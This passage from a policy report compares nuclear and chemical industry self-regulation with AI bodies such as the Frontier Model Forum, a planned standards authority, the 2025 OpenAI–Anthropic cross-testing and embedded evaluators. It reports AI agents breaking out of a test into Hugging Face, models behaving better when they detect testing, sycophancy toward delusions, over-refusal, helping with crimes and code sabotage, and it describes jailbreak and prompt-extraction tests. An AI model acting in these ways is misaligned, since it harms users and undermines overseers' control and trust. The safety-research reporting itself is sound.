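King and Lenox discuss the work of Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied both industries and called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO could report a stubborn utility to an agency that had the power to close its plant, so utilities had good reason to settle problems with INPO first. Chemical companies also faced regulators, but Responsible Care had no comparable way to bring government action against a member that performed poorly.

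Nuclear utilities also had more to fear from one another's accidents. After Three Mile Island, they could expect another meltdown to threaten every reactor in the country, including the well-run ones. Bhopal damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation, but a large, diversified company could survive a bad reputation in chemicals more easily than a utility could survive the loss of a reactor. Every nuclear operator belonged to INPO, so its members could not be worse than the industry as a whole, whereas most chemical firms never joined Responsible Care.

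Weak competition also made self-regulation easier for nuclear utilities. In the 1980s most electric utilities had local monopolies and state-regulated prices, so an engineer could show a visitor from another utility how to run a reactor better without giving away customers. Expelling a member was also less likely to look like an attempt to eliminate a competitor, which is an antitrust risk for chemical associations.

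After some states opened their electricity markets to competition, INPO reported in 2007 that its members had agreed to keep sharing safety information. They withheld data on costs and power sales and promised not to use what they learned for commercial advantage. This is INPO's own account, but it suggests that an established system can survive a level of competition that would have prevented it from forming. INPO still works closely with the regulator, and the two prepared NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which the United States submitted under the international nuclear safety convention.

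These differences between the industries all appeared together, so comparing the industries can't show how much each difference mattered. Another example from the oil spill commission helps a little. Electric utilities opposed federal rules on coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power stations, and adopted a voluntary plan instead. The Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Limited competition among utilities clearly didn't guarantee safety when no regulator enforced their promises, though one accident can't prove that the plan was useless.

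### What secrecy hides

INPO doesn't publish its grades, so people who live near a reactor can't find out whether it has a 1 or a 4. Members also try to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits. INPO encourages plants to show their results to the NRC, and the oil spill commission says INPO notifies the NRC of serious problems, but the public can't check whether it does so soon enough. Peach Bottom's history is public largely because Pate's letter ended up in the NRC's files.

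The argument for secrecy is the same as for the airlines' pooled data, that people speak more openly in confidence. If investors could see the grades, executives might also fight every low one, and inspectors from other utilities might become reluctant to give low grades.

Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether INPO works. INPO reported in 2007 that nuclear plants were running at more than 91% of their capacity, up from 63% in the early 1980s. The typical plant went from six automatic emergency shutdowns a year to none, and workers' radiation doses and accident rates fell to about a seventh of their earlier levels. INPO can't claim all the credit for these large improvements, because the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout and a utility earns more when its reactor runs without interruption. INPO's inspections also did not prevent the damage to a reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse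 plant in Ohio. In a 2002 report, INPO attributed that damage partly to a poor safety culture.

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because federal law made every large chemical plant report its emissions, whether or not it was a member. Nobody outside the nuclear industry can compare INPO's grades with later accidents. Responsible Care may therefore look worse than INPO partly because outsiders could measure it. INPO could reduce this problem by releasing its grades after a delay, for example ten years. The grades would no longer embarrass current managers, but researchers could still check whether low grades had predicted trouble. Delayed release might also suit the outside assessors who now work inside some AI companies.

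## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards body

Frontier developers have had an industry safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, since 2023, but it has far less power over its members than INPO has over nuclear utilities. The Forum publishes guidance and passes confidential warnings between its members. Its revenue was $3 million in its 2025 financial year. By September 2026, three of the Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were planning a second body to set standards for testing and auditing AI models.

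### Who belongs to the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum in July 2023 in a joint statement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and these six were still the only members in June 2026. Neither Elon Musk's AI company nor any Chinese developer is a member.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to be able to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can trail the leaders by several months and still qualify. Applicants must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for managing those risks, support outside research and help fund the Forum for at least three years.

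Another membership condition is a safety review process that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a model's deployment. The company doesn't have to show that a review has ever delayed a deployment, or say what review result would delay one. The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes had the same weakness. The Forum's membership page also lists no penalty for a company that meets the conditions when it joins and later stops.

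Executive director Chris Meserole runs the Forum under a board of its members' representatives. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees pay for it, and it has a policy against lobbying. Most of the board members listed in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) work on policy. For example, Anthropic sent its head of global affairs, and OpenAI sent its head of national security policy.

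The Forum's revenue in 2025 was about $500,000 per member, compared with roughly $3.8 million per utility for INPO in 2010. The Forum's revenue is enough to organise meetings and write reports, but not to keep teams of inspectors inside six large companies.

### Guidance and grants

By July 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, according to its *Publications*. One brief sorts biological evaluation results into those developers should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep private. Another describes an emerging consensus on when a model's biological knowledge warrants further assessment or stronger safeguards.

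This guidance is useful to a company writing its first safety policy. But it doesn't bind anyone, and a document that records what six competitors agree on tends to leave out anything that even one of them dislikes.

The Forum's founders and several philanthropic donors also set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund in late 2023. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to another 11 in November 2025. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, many with photographs, about problems in laboratory work with viruses. Developers, regulators and academics can use it to check whether a model gives dangerous practical help. This is precompetitive work in the ordinary sense, much like the drug companies' kidney tests.

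A separate non-profit, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over. There is no sign that the Forum has steered money away from research its members might find awkward, but the organisation that awards the grants now answers to companies whose models the recipients may test.

### What members agreed to share

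In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to exchange safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* names three categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), or tampering with training data |
| Threats | Signs that someone is trying to break into or manipulate a model |
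| Capabilities of concern | Evidence that a model could help make weapons, attack computer systems or act autonomously |

The Forum had already tried this on a small scale. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies.

The agreement covers only severe risks particular to the most advanced models. It would probably exclude a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions or a biased hiring tool. Its three categories also seem to leave out developers' own mistakes. Airline crews report their own errors, but the Forum's examples are all flaws in models, attacks by outsiders or dangerous abilities. If a company skipped a test because a release was late, the categories would not clearly cover it, even though competitors could learn a lot from how it happened.

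Sharing is also voluntary, so a member can keep quiet about something the agreement does cover.

### Confidentiality and antitrust

The Forum can't protect its members by aggregating their data, as MITRE does for airlines and car makers, because a developer needs the actual jailbreak to fix its model. Confidentiality therefore depends mostly on rules about what recipients do with the information.

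The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents. Most are explicitly limited to safety or security. For instance, a member may train its model on artificial examples inspired by a rival's report, but only to close a known safety gap.

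Such rules are easiest to follow for jailbreaks, which have little use except in attack or defence. They are harder to follow for capabilities of concern. If a developer warns the others that its unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, they can prepare their defences, but they also learn roughly how advanced the model is and perhaps that a release is near. Their staff can't forget this when they discuss their own plans.

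The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure antitrust compliance, but doesn't describe them. Its members' lawyers may still have doubts. *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole's (2026) written testimony to a congressional subcommittee, called for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

### What the first year produced

In February 2026 the Forum reported in its *Progress Update* that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about vulnerabilities. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should answer dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, along with datasets for testing the models. Dual-use prompts, such as a question about how a virus infects cells, could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

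In the update, the Forum also announced a plan to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. By May it was saying the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

Nobody outside the Forum can check that, because it hasn't said how many warnings members sent, how quickly they sent them, or which safeguards anyone changed as a result. It is also unclear whether all six contribute or a few supply most of the material. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online discussion, noted that the full agreement isn't public either, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

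The same commenter saw value in a private channel because a company's lawyers and press office may let researchers show worrying results to other developers even if they would never approve publication. Publishing a working jailbreak would also help attackers.

But the Forum could release totals without releasing any attacks. For example, using invented figures, it could report that members shared 40 jailbreaks in a year, that they took a median of three days to pass each one on, and that ten still worked on at least one other member's model a month later. An attacker would learn almost nothing from such figures, but outsiders could see whether members acted on the warnings. PARTS publishes more than this about car makers, and the Forum has only six companies to collect figures from.

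### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum's May 2026 brief argues that people often confuse three activities. Information sharing is a continuing exchange from which everyone is supposed to learn. Incident reporting means notifying an authority after a particular event, usually because the law requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it.

During a safety test in 2026, for example, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and code. Shutting the agents out and repairing any damage would be incident response. Telling a government agency what had happened would be incident reporting, and explaining to Anthropic and Google how the agents got out of the test would be information sharing. A company could do any one of these well and neglect the other two.

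The brief recommends that laws define reportable incidents narrowly, since an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss a serious one. Companies would report most near misses through voluntary channels. The brief also warns against making companies report to a regulator whatever they tell each other, because they would then tell each other less.

These are reasonable points, and the airlines' experience supports the last one. But they also suit the companies that pay for the Forum, because those companies would face fewer legal duties. The comparison with aviation is also incomplete, because the FAA helps review airline crews' reports and so learns about near misses even when it can't punish anyone for them. The Forum has so far shared information only among its members, although it says it is exploring exchanges with governments. Until those begin, only the companies with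 the most to lose from stricter rules might know about a series of near misses at several developers.

### Is stopping copycats a safety measure?

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, which means training on a competitor's outputs without permission. The Chinese companies they suspected of this were also their commercial rivals.

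The safety argument is that distillation copies a model's abilities but not necessarily its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the example that a copy can keep most of the original's coding skill while learning little of its safety training. Meserole told Congress that if the copier then releases its model openly, anyone can use it for cyberattacks without safeguards to stop them. He also warned that hostile states could use copied models against the United States.

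Others treat copying mainly as theft or a threat to national security. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, calls the companies' cooperation a strong first step. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* describes industry defences as necessary but insufficient and argues that the government should act too.

Two hypothetical cases separate the safety motive for detecting distillation from the commercial one. A copy that kept all the original's safeguards would be much less dangerous than one without them, but it would still break the original developer's terms of service and take its customers, so the developer would surely still want to stop it. An equally capable model that a rival trained without copying anyone and released without safeguards would be just as dangerous as an unsafe copy, but detecting distillation would do nothing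 to stop it.

So the work is probably both a safety measure and a commercial defence. The Forum's brief plausibly explains how copying could cause harm, but it doesn't measure how much more dangerous copied models are than other models of similar ability. Without that evidence, it is hard to say how much of the effort would be justified on safety grounds alone.

The distinction matters under the agreement, which limits most uses of shared information to safety and security, and under antitrust law. Companies that tell each other how to recognise suspicious traffic can still decide separately whom to block, but if they agree to refuse the same customers, they have organised something close to a boycott, which even the 2015 cybersecurity law doesn't protect. Meserole complained earlier that antitrust worries had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation. That is compatible with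 Bloomberg's report if members were exchanging signs of copying but avoiding discussion of a joint response.

### From a federal watchdog to a private one

The planned standards body was first proposed as one that the government would oversee. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation funded by the brokerage firms it regulates, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

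Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea of a standards body, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). But the heads of the three leading developers wanted different things. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, while Altman proposed an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies.

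The White House considered a joint public-private body and drafted an executive order. The effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly objected, according to 李's Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

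According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies had been talking privately before Amodei publicly called on 12 September for joint work on testing and auditing. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported.

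On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead with the standards body without government oversight. They hoped to launch it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

| | Hassabis's proposal, July | Companies' plan, September |
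|---|---|---|
| Government role | Federal oversight | No oversight |
| Who reviews models | Independent technical experts | Outside testers, possibly the authority too |
| Funding | Industry | Not announced |
| Voting | Not announced | Not announced |
| Power over releases | Voluntary reviews at first, perhaps compulsory later | Not announced |

### What the authority would do

The authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety incidents. It would also set qualifications for independent auditors and turn the companies' voluntary promises into more specific standards.

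The working group hasn't settled whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group think it lacks the resources for increasingly complex tests. They want to supplement the government's tests, but nobody has decided how to divide the work.

Its independence will depend partly on who runs it. People under discussion to lead it include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Commerce Department's centre, and Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The group hadn't approached everyone on the list.

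Christiano and Barnes know the subject well, but each would have a conflict of interest. Christiano would advise on standards for a company whose foundation he helps govern. Barnes would advise a body that decides which auditors are qualified, and METR might need its approval.

### Arguments for and against the plan

The best argument for the authority is that a common standard would reduce what a developer loses by testing for longer than its rivals, which would ease the collective-action problem that Askell and colleagues described. The car makers' promise on automatic braking suggests that companies can also act sooner than a regulator would, at least on a modest goal.

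An essay in Lawfare addresses the same problem by recommending self-regulation on the FINRA model, but under federal supervision. It therefore supports Hassabis's proposal more than the companies' current plan. American brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. A private AI authority would have no such power over developers unless a law or contract granted it.

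*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation wasn't enough for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes create a new organisation to answer public concern, whether or not it solves the problem. The Forum's record supports this worry, since supporting standards has been part of its job from the beginning.

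Companies outside the group have a more direct objection, as some fear they could face rules they had no part in writing. The authority would decide which models are advanced enough to need assessment. The founders don't expect its first assessments to cover Meta or most developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, but it could apply its standards to them later if their models became capable enough.

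That fear has some basis in the history of safety codes. A test that suits a model running on its developer's own servers could shut out open models, much as the steel makers' vote shut out plastic conduit. For example, developers couldn't comply with a rule requiring them to monitor every user once people had downloaded the model. There may be good safety reasons for such a rule, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic shouldn't be the only ones deciding whether those reasons are good enough.

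Outsiders may write their own rules. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, which had more than 120 members, proposed guidelines called SAFE, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Competition between standards could expose weak ones, but it could also let each developer choose the standard that is easiest to meet.

### Would the least willing member set the level?

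In the Forum's information exchange, one reluctant member can't easily stop the others from sharing. If Meta shares nothing, Google can still warn Anthropic about a jailbreak. Only three of the six members took part in the work on distillation, so some can evidently cooperate more closely than others. The danger is that a company takes warnings without giving any, but the other members can notice this even if the public can't.

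The Forum's guidance is more exposed to the problem. The Forum doesn't say publicly how its board votes, but a paper that claims industry consensus is hard to publish over a member's objection. Nothing the Forum has published stops a member from doing more than the guidance suggests, but the Forum has also announced no penalty for doing less, so the guidance is weaker than a minimum requirement.

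The planned authority has a harder task because it aims to set a common standard. A standard built from the companies' existing promises will depend on how the authority combines them. Suppose one company has promised outside tests for biological, cyber and autonomy risks, a second only for biological and cyber risks, and a third only for biological and autonomy risks. If the standard includes only what all three have promised, it covers only biological risks and no company has to do anything new. If it includes everything that any of them has promised, the second and third companies must each add a test.

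Each founder would have considerable power to insist on the weaker version, whatever the voting rules. An authority that lost Google or OpenAI in its first year would have little credibility, and the other founders would know this when they negotiated. Independent directors would help only if they could set a standard over a founder's objection and that founder had a reason to stay.

It is currently hard to see what that reason would be. Unlike INPO, the authority would have no link to insurance and no regulator behind it, so an AI developer that failed an audit could leave and keep selling its models. The White House might step in if the companies failed to agree, but it wasn't pressing for new regulation in September, so the threat was weak. Large customers or insurers could give the standard some force by refusing to deal with developers that fell short, provided each decided independently.

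The authority will also have to decide what its auditors check. If they only confirm that a developer has a safety policy and follows it, they may achieve as little as certification did in the chemical industry. Auditors who run their own tests could find problems the developer missed, but the developer would have to give them much more access.

The September reports do not suggest that members would be forbidden to exceed the standard. It could still become a ceiling in practice if customers and officials treated every model that passed as equally safe. Publishing each developer's results would give the more careful ones a reason to exceed the standard, as publishing each brand's figures did during the automatic braking promise. The functions described so far include rules for reporting incidents, but not the publication of test scores. By contrast, an agreement on when members may release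 their models could delay the most careful company along with the least careful one.

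## OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies planning the new authority, had already run safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025. They published the results on 27 August. The tests examined alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, even when a user or a situation pushes it to do otherwise.

### Who tested what

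OpenAI (2025) tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, dates Anthropic's side of the work to June and July.

| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
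|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Following instructions, jailbreaks, false answers, deception | Misuse, flattery, self-preservation, sabotage |
| Method | Mostly fixed sets of prompts | Long simulated conversations run by AI agents, and hand-built scenarios |
| Grading | Often automatic, with some checks by hand | Largely by Claude models |

OpenAI accessed Claude through the public API, which customers use to connect their own software to a model. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the model, such as filters, because they would have interrupted the tests. The results therefore describe models without some of their usual protections.

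Each company used tests it had already built, and OpenAI changed its own as little as possible. This avoided the lowest-common-denominator problem of having to agree on tests that neither company would find embarrassing. OpenAI doesn't mention the companies checking each other's findings before publication, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic had a chance to correct mistakes or ask for changes.

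### Following instructions

A business that builds a service on a chatbot gives it standing instructions in a system prompt, which users don't normally see. If a user's request conflicts with these instructions, the model should usually follow the instructions. In one test, the system prompt contained a password, and simulated users tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. When users tried over several messages to talk the models out of their instructions, the Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3.

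OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks by disguising each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways and scoring the answers with an automatic grader. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. The grader recognised blunt refusals but often marked a model down for steering the user towards something harmless, which the Claude models did more often. Claude did have one real weakness, as it was more easily fooled by harmful requests phrased as questions about the past.

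OpenAI also used 13 artificial scenarios, designed with the testing organisation Apollo Research, in which a model had an incentive to deceive the people it worked for. It ran each scenario 100 times and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Some models' outputs mentioned that the situation looked like a test, and a model may behave better when it detects one.

### Refusing to answer or answering wrongly

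The two companies' models differed most on factual questions that they had to answer without searching the web. The Claude models refused up to 70% of these questions. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, refused far less often but made more false statements. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models.

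On one set of short questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Whether caution is better then depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cautious model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 12 right and 18 wrong. A bolder model answers everything and gets 40 right and 60 wrong. If a right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs *k*, their scores are:

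*cautious: 12 − 18k*

*bold: 40 − 60k*

The scores are equal when *k*, the penalty for a wrong answer, is two-thirds. The cautious model is better if the penalty is higher, as it might be in medicine, and the bolder one is probably better for trivia. OpenAI wrote that Claude's refusals limited its usefulness. It also wrote that all the models did extremely well when they could search the web, so the test is a poor guide to ordinary use.

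Anthropic counted a different kind of refusal, in which a model turns down a reasonable request because it looks harmful. By this measure o3 was the most cautious, refusing wrongly in about 4% of extreme cases, while Sonnet 4 did so in less than 1%. Each company, using its own definition of refusal, found the other's model too reluctant.

### Misuse and flattery

Anthropic found the clearest differences between the models when simulated users asked for help with serious crimes, including terrorist attacks and making drugs or biological weapons. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing to help than o3 or the Claude models, and often needed little persuasion. Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3, while Opus 4 sometimes helped.

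All the models flattered users to some degree. In the most worrying cases, a model at first pushed back against a simulated user's delusions, then began to agree with them. Anthropic saw this most often in GPT-4.1 and its own Opus 4. Overall, it judged o3 better aligned than Opus 4, which was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. It wasn't acutely worried that any of the models would cause a catastrophe by sabotage or escaping control, but it remained somewhat concerned about misuse and flattery in all of them except o3.

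OpenAI also published a result that favored its competitor, reporting that Claude beat o3 at keeping to instructions. Publishing such results shows that neither company was simply using safety tests as advertising. But each knew that the other was about to publish results on its models too, which gave both a reason to be polite.

### Why the scores couldn't rank the companies

OpenAI's testers found many of their trick conversations by attacking OpenAI's own models, then replayed them on Claude. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all possible tricks, but mostly different ones. If testers collect 100 tricks that work on model A and try them on model B, A fails all 100 and B fails about ten, so B looks ten times safer even though the two are equally robust.

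OpenAI acknowledged that this was one reason to expect Claude to do well. The deception scenarios had the same bias, because OpenAI and Apollo Research had developed most of them against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. The near tie on those scenarios may therefore slightly overstate Claude's relative performance.

Differences in access put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Most of Anthropic's tests connected OpenAI's models to tools in a way OpenAI advises customers against, which may have made its reasoning models perform worse. Some tests required the tester to write the start of a model's reply, which OpenAI's interface didn't let outsiders do. Anthropic left out a stronger model, o3-pro, because of problems with the interface, according to VentureBeat.

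OpenAI also disadvantaged its own models in one test, which measured whether a model acting as a maths tutor could resist giving away the answer. OpenAI's models accept an extra layer of instructions from the business using them, and o3 scored above 0.98 with this layer. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left the layer out when comparing the models. This made the comparison fairer but less like the way customers used the models.

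Anthropic's reliance on Claude as a grader is harder to assess. OpenAI read the answers and found that its automatic grader was scoring Claude unfairly. A Claude grader could have made similar mistakes with OpenAI's models, perhaps because their style of refusal differs from Claude's.

The tests also came too late to affect any decision to release the models. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the companies published the results, and they have since replaced all six models, so the scores are now only of historical interest.

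The more lasting question is whether a competitor can find problems a company has missed. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings broadly matched what it had seen internally and the areas it was already working on, though it valued some unfamiliar tests, including ones on whistleblowing and spirituality. This is weaker evidence of blind spots than one would expect from Felstead's argument for cross-testing, but a company has an obvious reason to write that it already knew about its faults.

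### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access

On 1 August 2025, before the results came out, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic objected to OpenAI engineers using its coding tool, Claude Code, before GPT-5 launched. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products.

OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety, according to The Decoder. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quoted an OpenAI spokeswoman who called such comparisons standard in the industry and said it was disappointing to lose access when Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic replied that it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Both companies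 said the cut-off was unrelated to their joint exercise, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

The exception for safety testing is sensible but hard to apply. Suppose OpenAI asks Claude 1,000 questions about self-harm, finds that Claude handles some of them better than GPT-5 does, and retrains GPT-5 accordingly. OpenAI has made its model safer, but it has also improved a competing product, and Anthropic would have to decide whether that breaks its terms. A company that tests a competitor's model therefore depends on the competitor's permission, and could lose it after a commercial dispute or an unwelcome result.

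### Open tests instead of a second exchange

Neither company appears to have announced a second exchange by early December 2026. Researchers have instead tested many companies' models without any exchange.

Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme worked with Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between competing principles. Anthropic reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, as did models from the same company. The researchers also used the results to find contradictions in a developer's written rules for its model. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described further failures in several companies' models, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud. One of its five authors works for the UK's AI Security Institute,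 a government body.

Anthropic has also released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create situations and test another model in them, much as they did in the 2025 exercise. Public benchmarks such as MASK, for deception, and HarmBench, for jailbreaks, are useful as shared precompetitive tools because anyone can repeat a test and check a company's figures. Developers can use them without making any agreement with their rivals. But a developer can also train a model to pass public tests without improving its behavior elsewhere, so testers still need some tests that the developer hasn't seen.

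Open tools also don't give outsiders access to unreleased models. The US government's AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 to get access to their major new models before and after release, NIST announced.

### Putting assessors inside the companies

Even testing a finished model shortly before release may be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and the danger during that time depends partly on how well the company monitors it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, as some did in 2025. Apollo Research proposes putting outside evaluators in the company's offices with the same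 access as employees. Apollo Research would get work from this, but the argument doesn't depend on who does the evaluating.

In early 2026, Anthropic gave an outside tester from METR better access. The tester spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. Anthropic seems very unlikely to give an OpenAI engineer the same opportunity.

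In September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. Its six members have company laptops, desks and access to internal tools, roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place in large banks. Unlike those examiners, whom a bank can't ask to leave, the METR team works at Anthropic by agreement.

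OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models undermine efforts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation.

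Each organisation at OpenAI works within an agreed scope. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to that level of access. A narrow scope makes it easier to finish useful work in six weeks, but assessors could miss a problem just outside it.

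Evaluator independence is also complicated. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Apollo Research helped OpenAI build the deception tests in 2025 and has since studied how well OpenAI's training prevents deception, so it will be assessing a company it has worked with closely. That experience should help Apollo notice things a newcomer would miss, but it could also make Apollo slower to question methods it helped develop. This is presumably why OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest.

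### What the assessors can publish

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian-language account, lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built among them. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

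OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work, and calls this essential to the arrangement.

METR soon had to use the equivalent right at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, not only the categories it had described in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important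 kinds of evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

Readers therefore know that they are taking much of the assessment on trust, which is more than the public learns about INPO's inspections. But other researchers still cannot check METR's reasoning, and this is a bigger problem because METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR can at least disagree in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated R&D.

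### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also learn from talking to staff, who need to know what they may reveal. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported.

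The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

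These accounts are partly compatible. Korbak's job could have been to talk to METR, and he could still have shared something in a way that OpenAI's rules forbade. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the researchers shared and what METR was entitled to receive.

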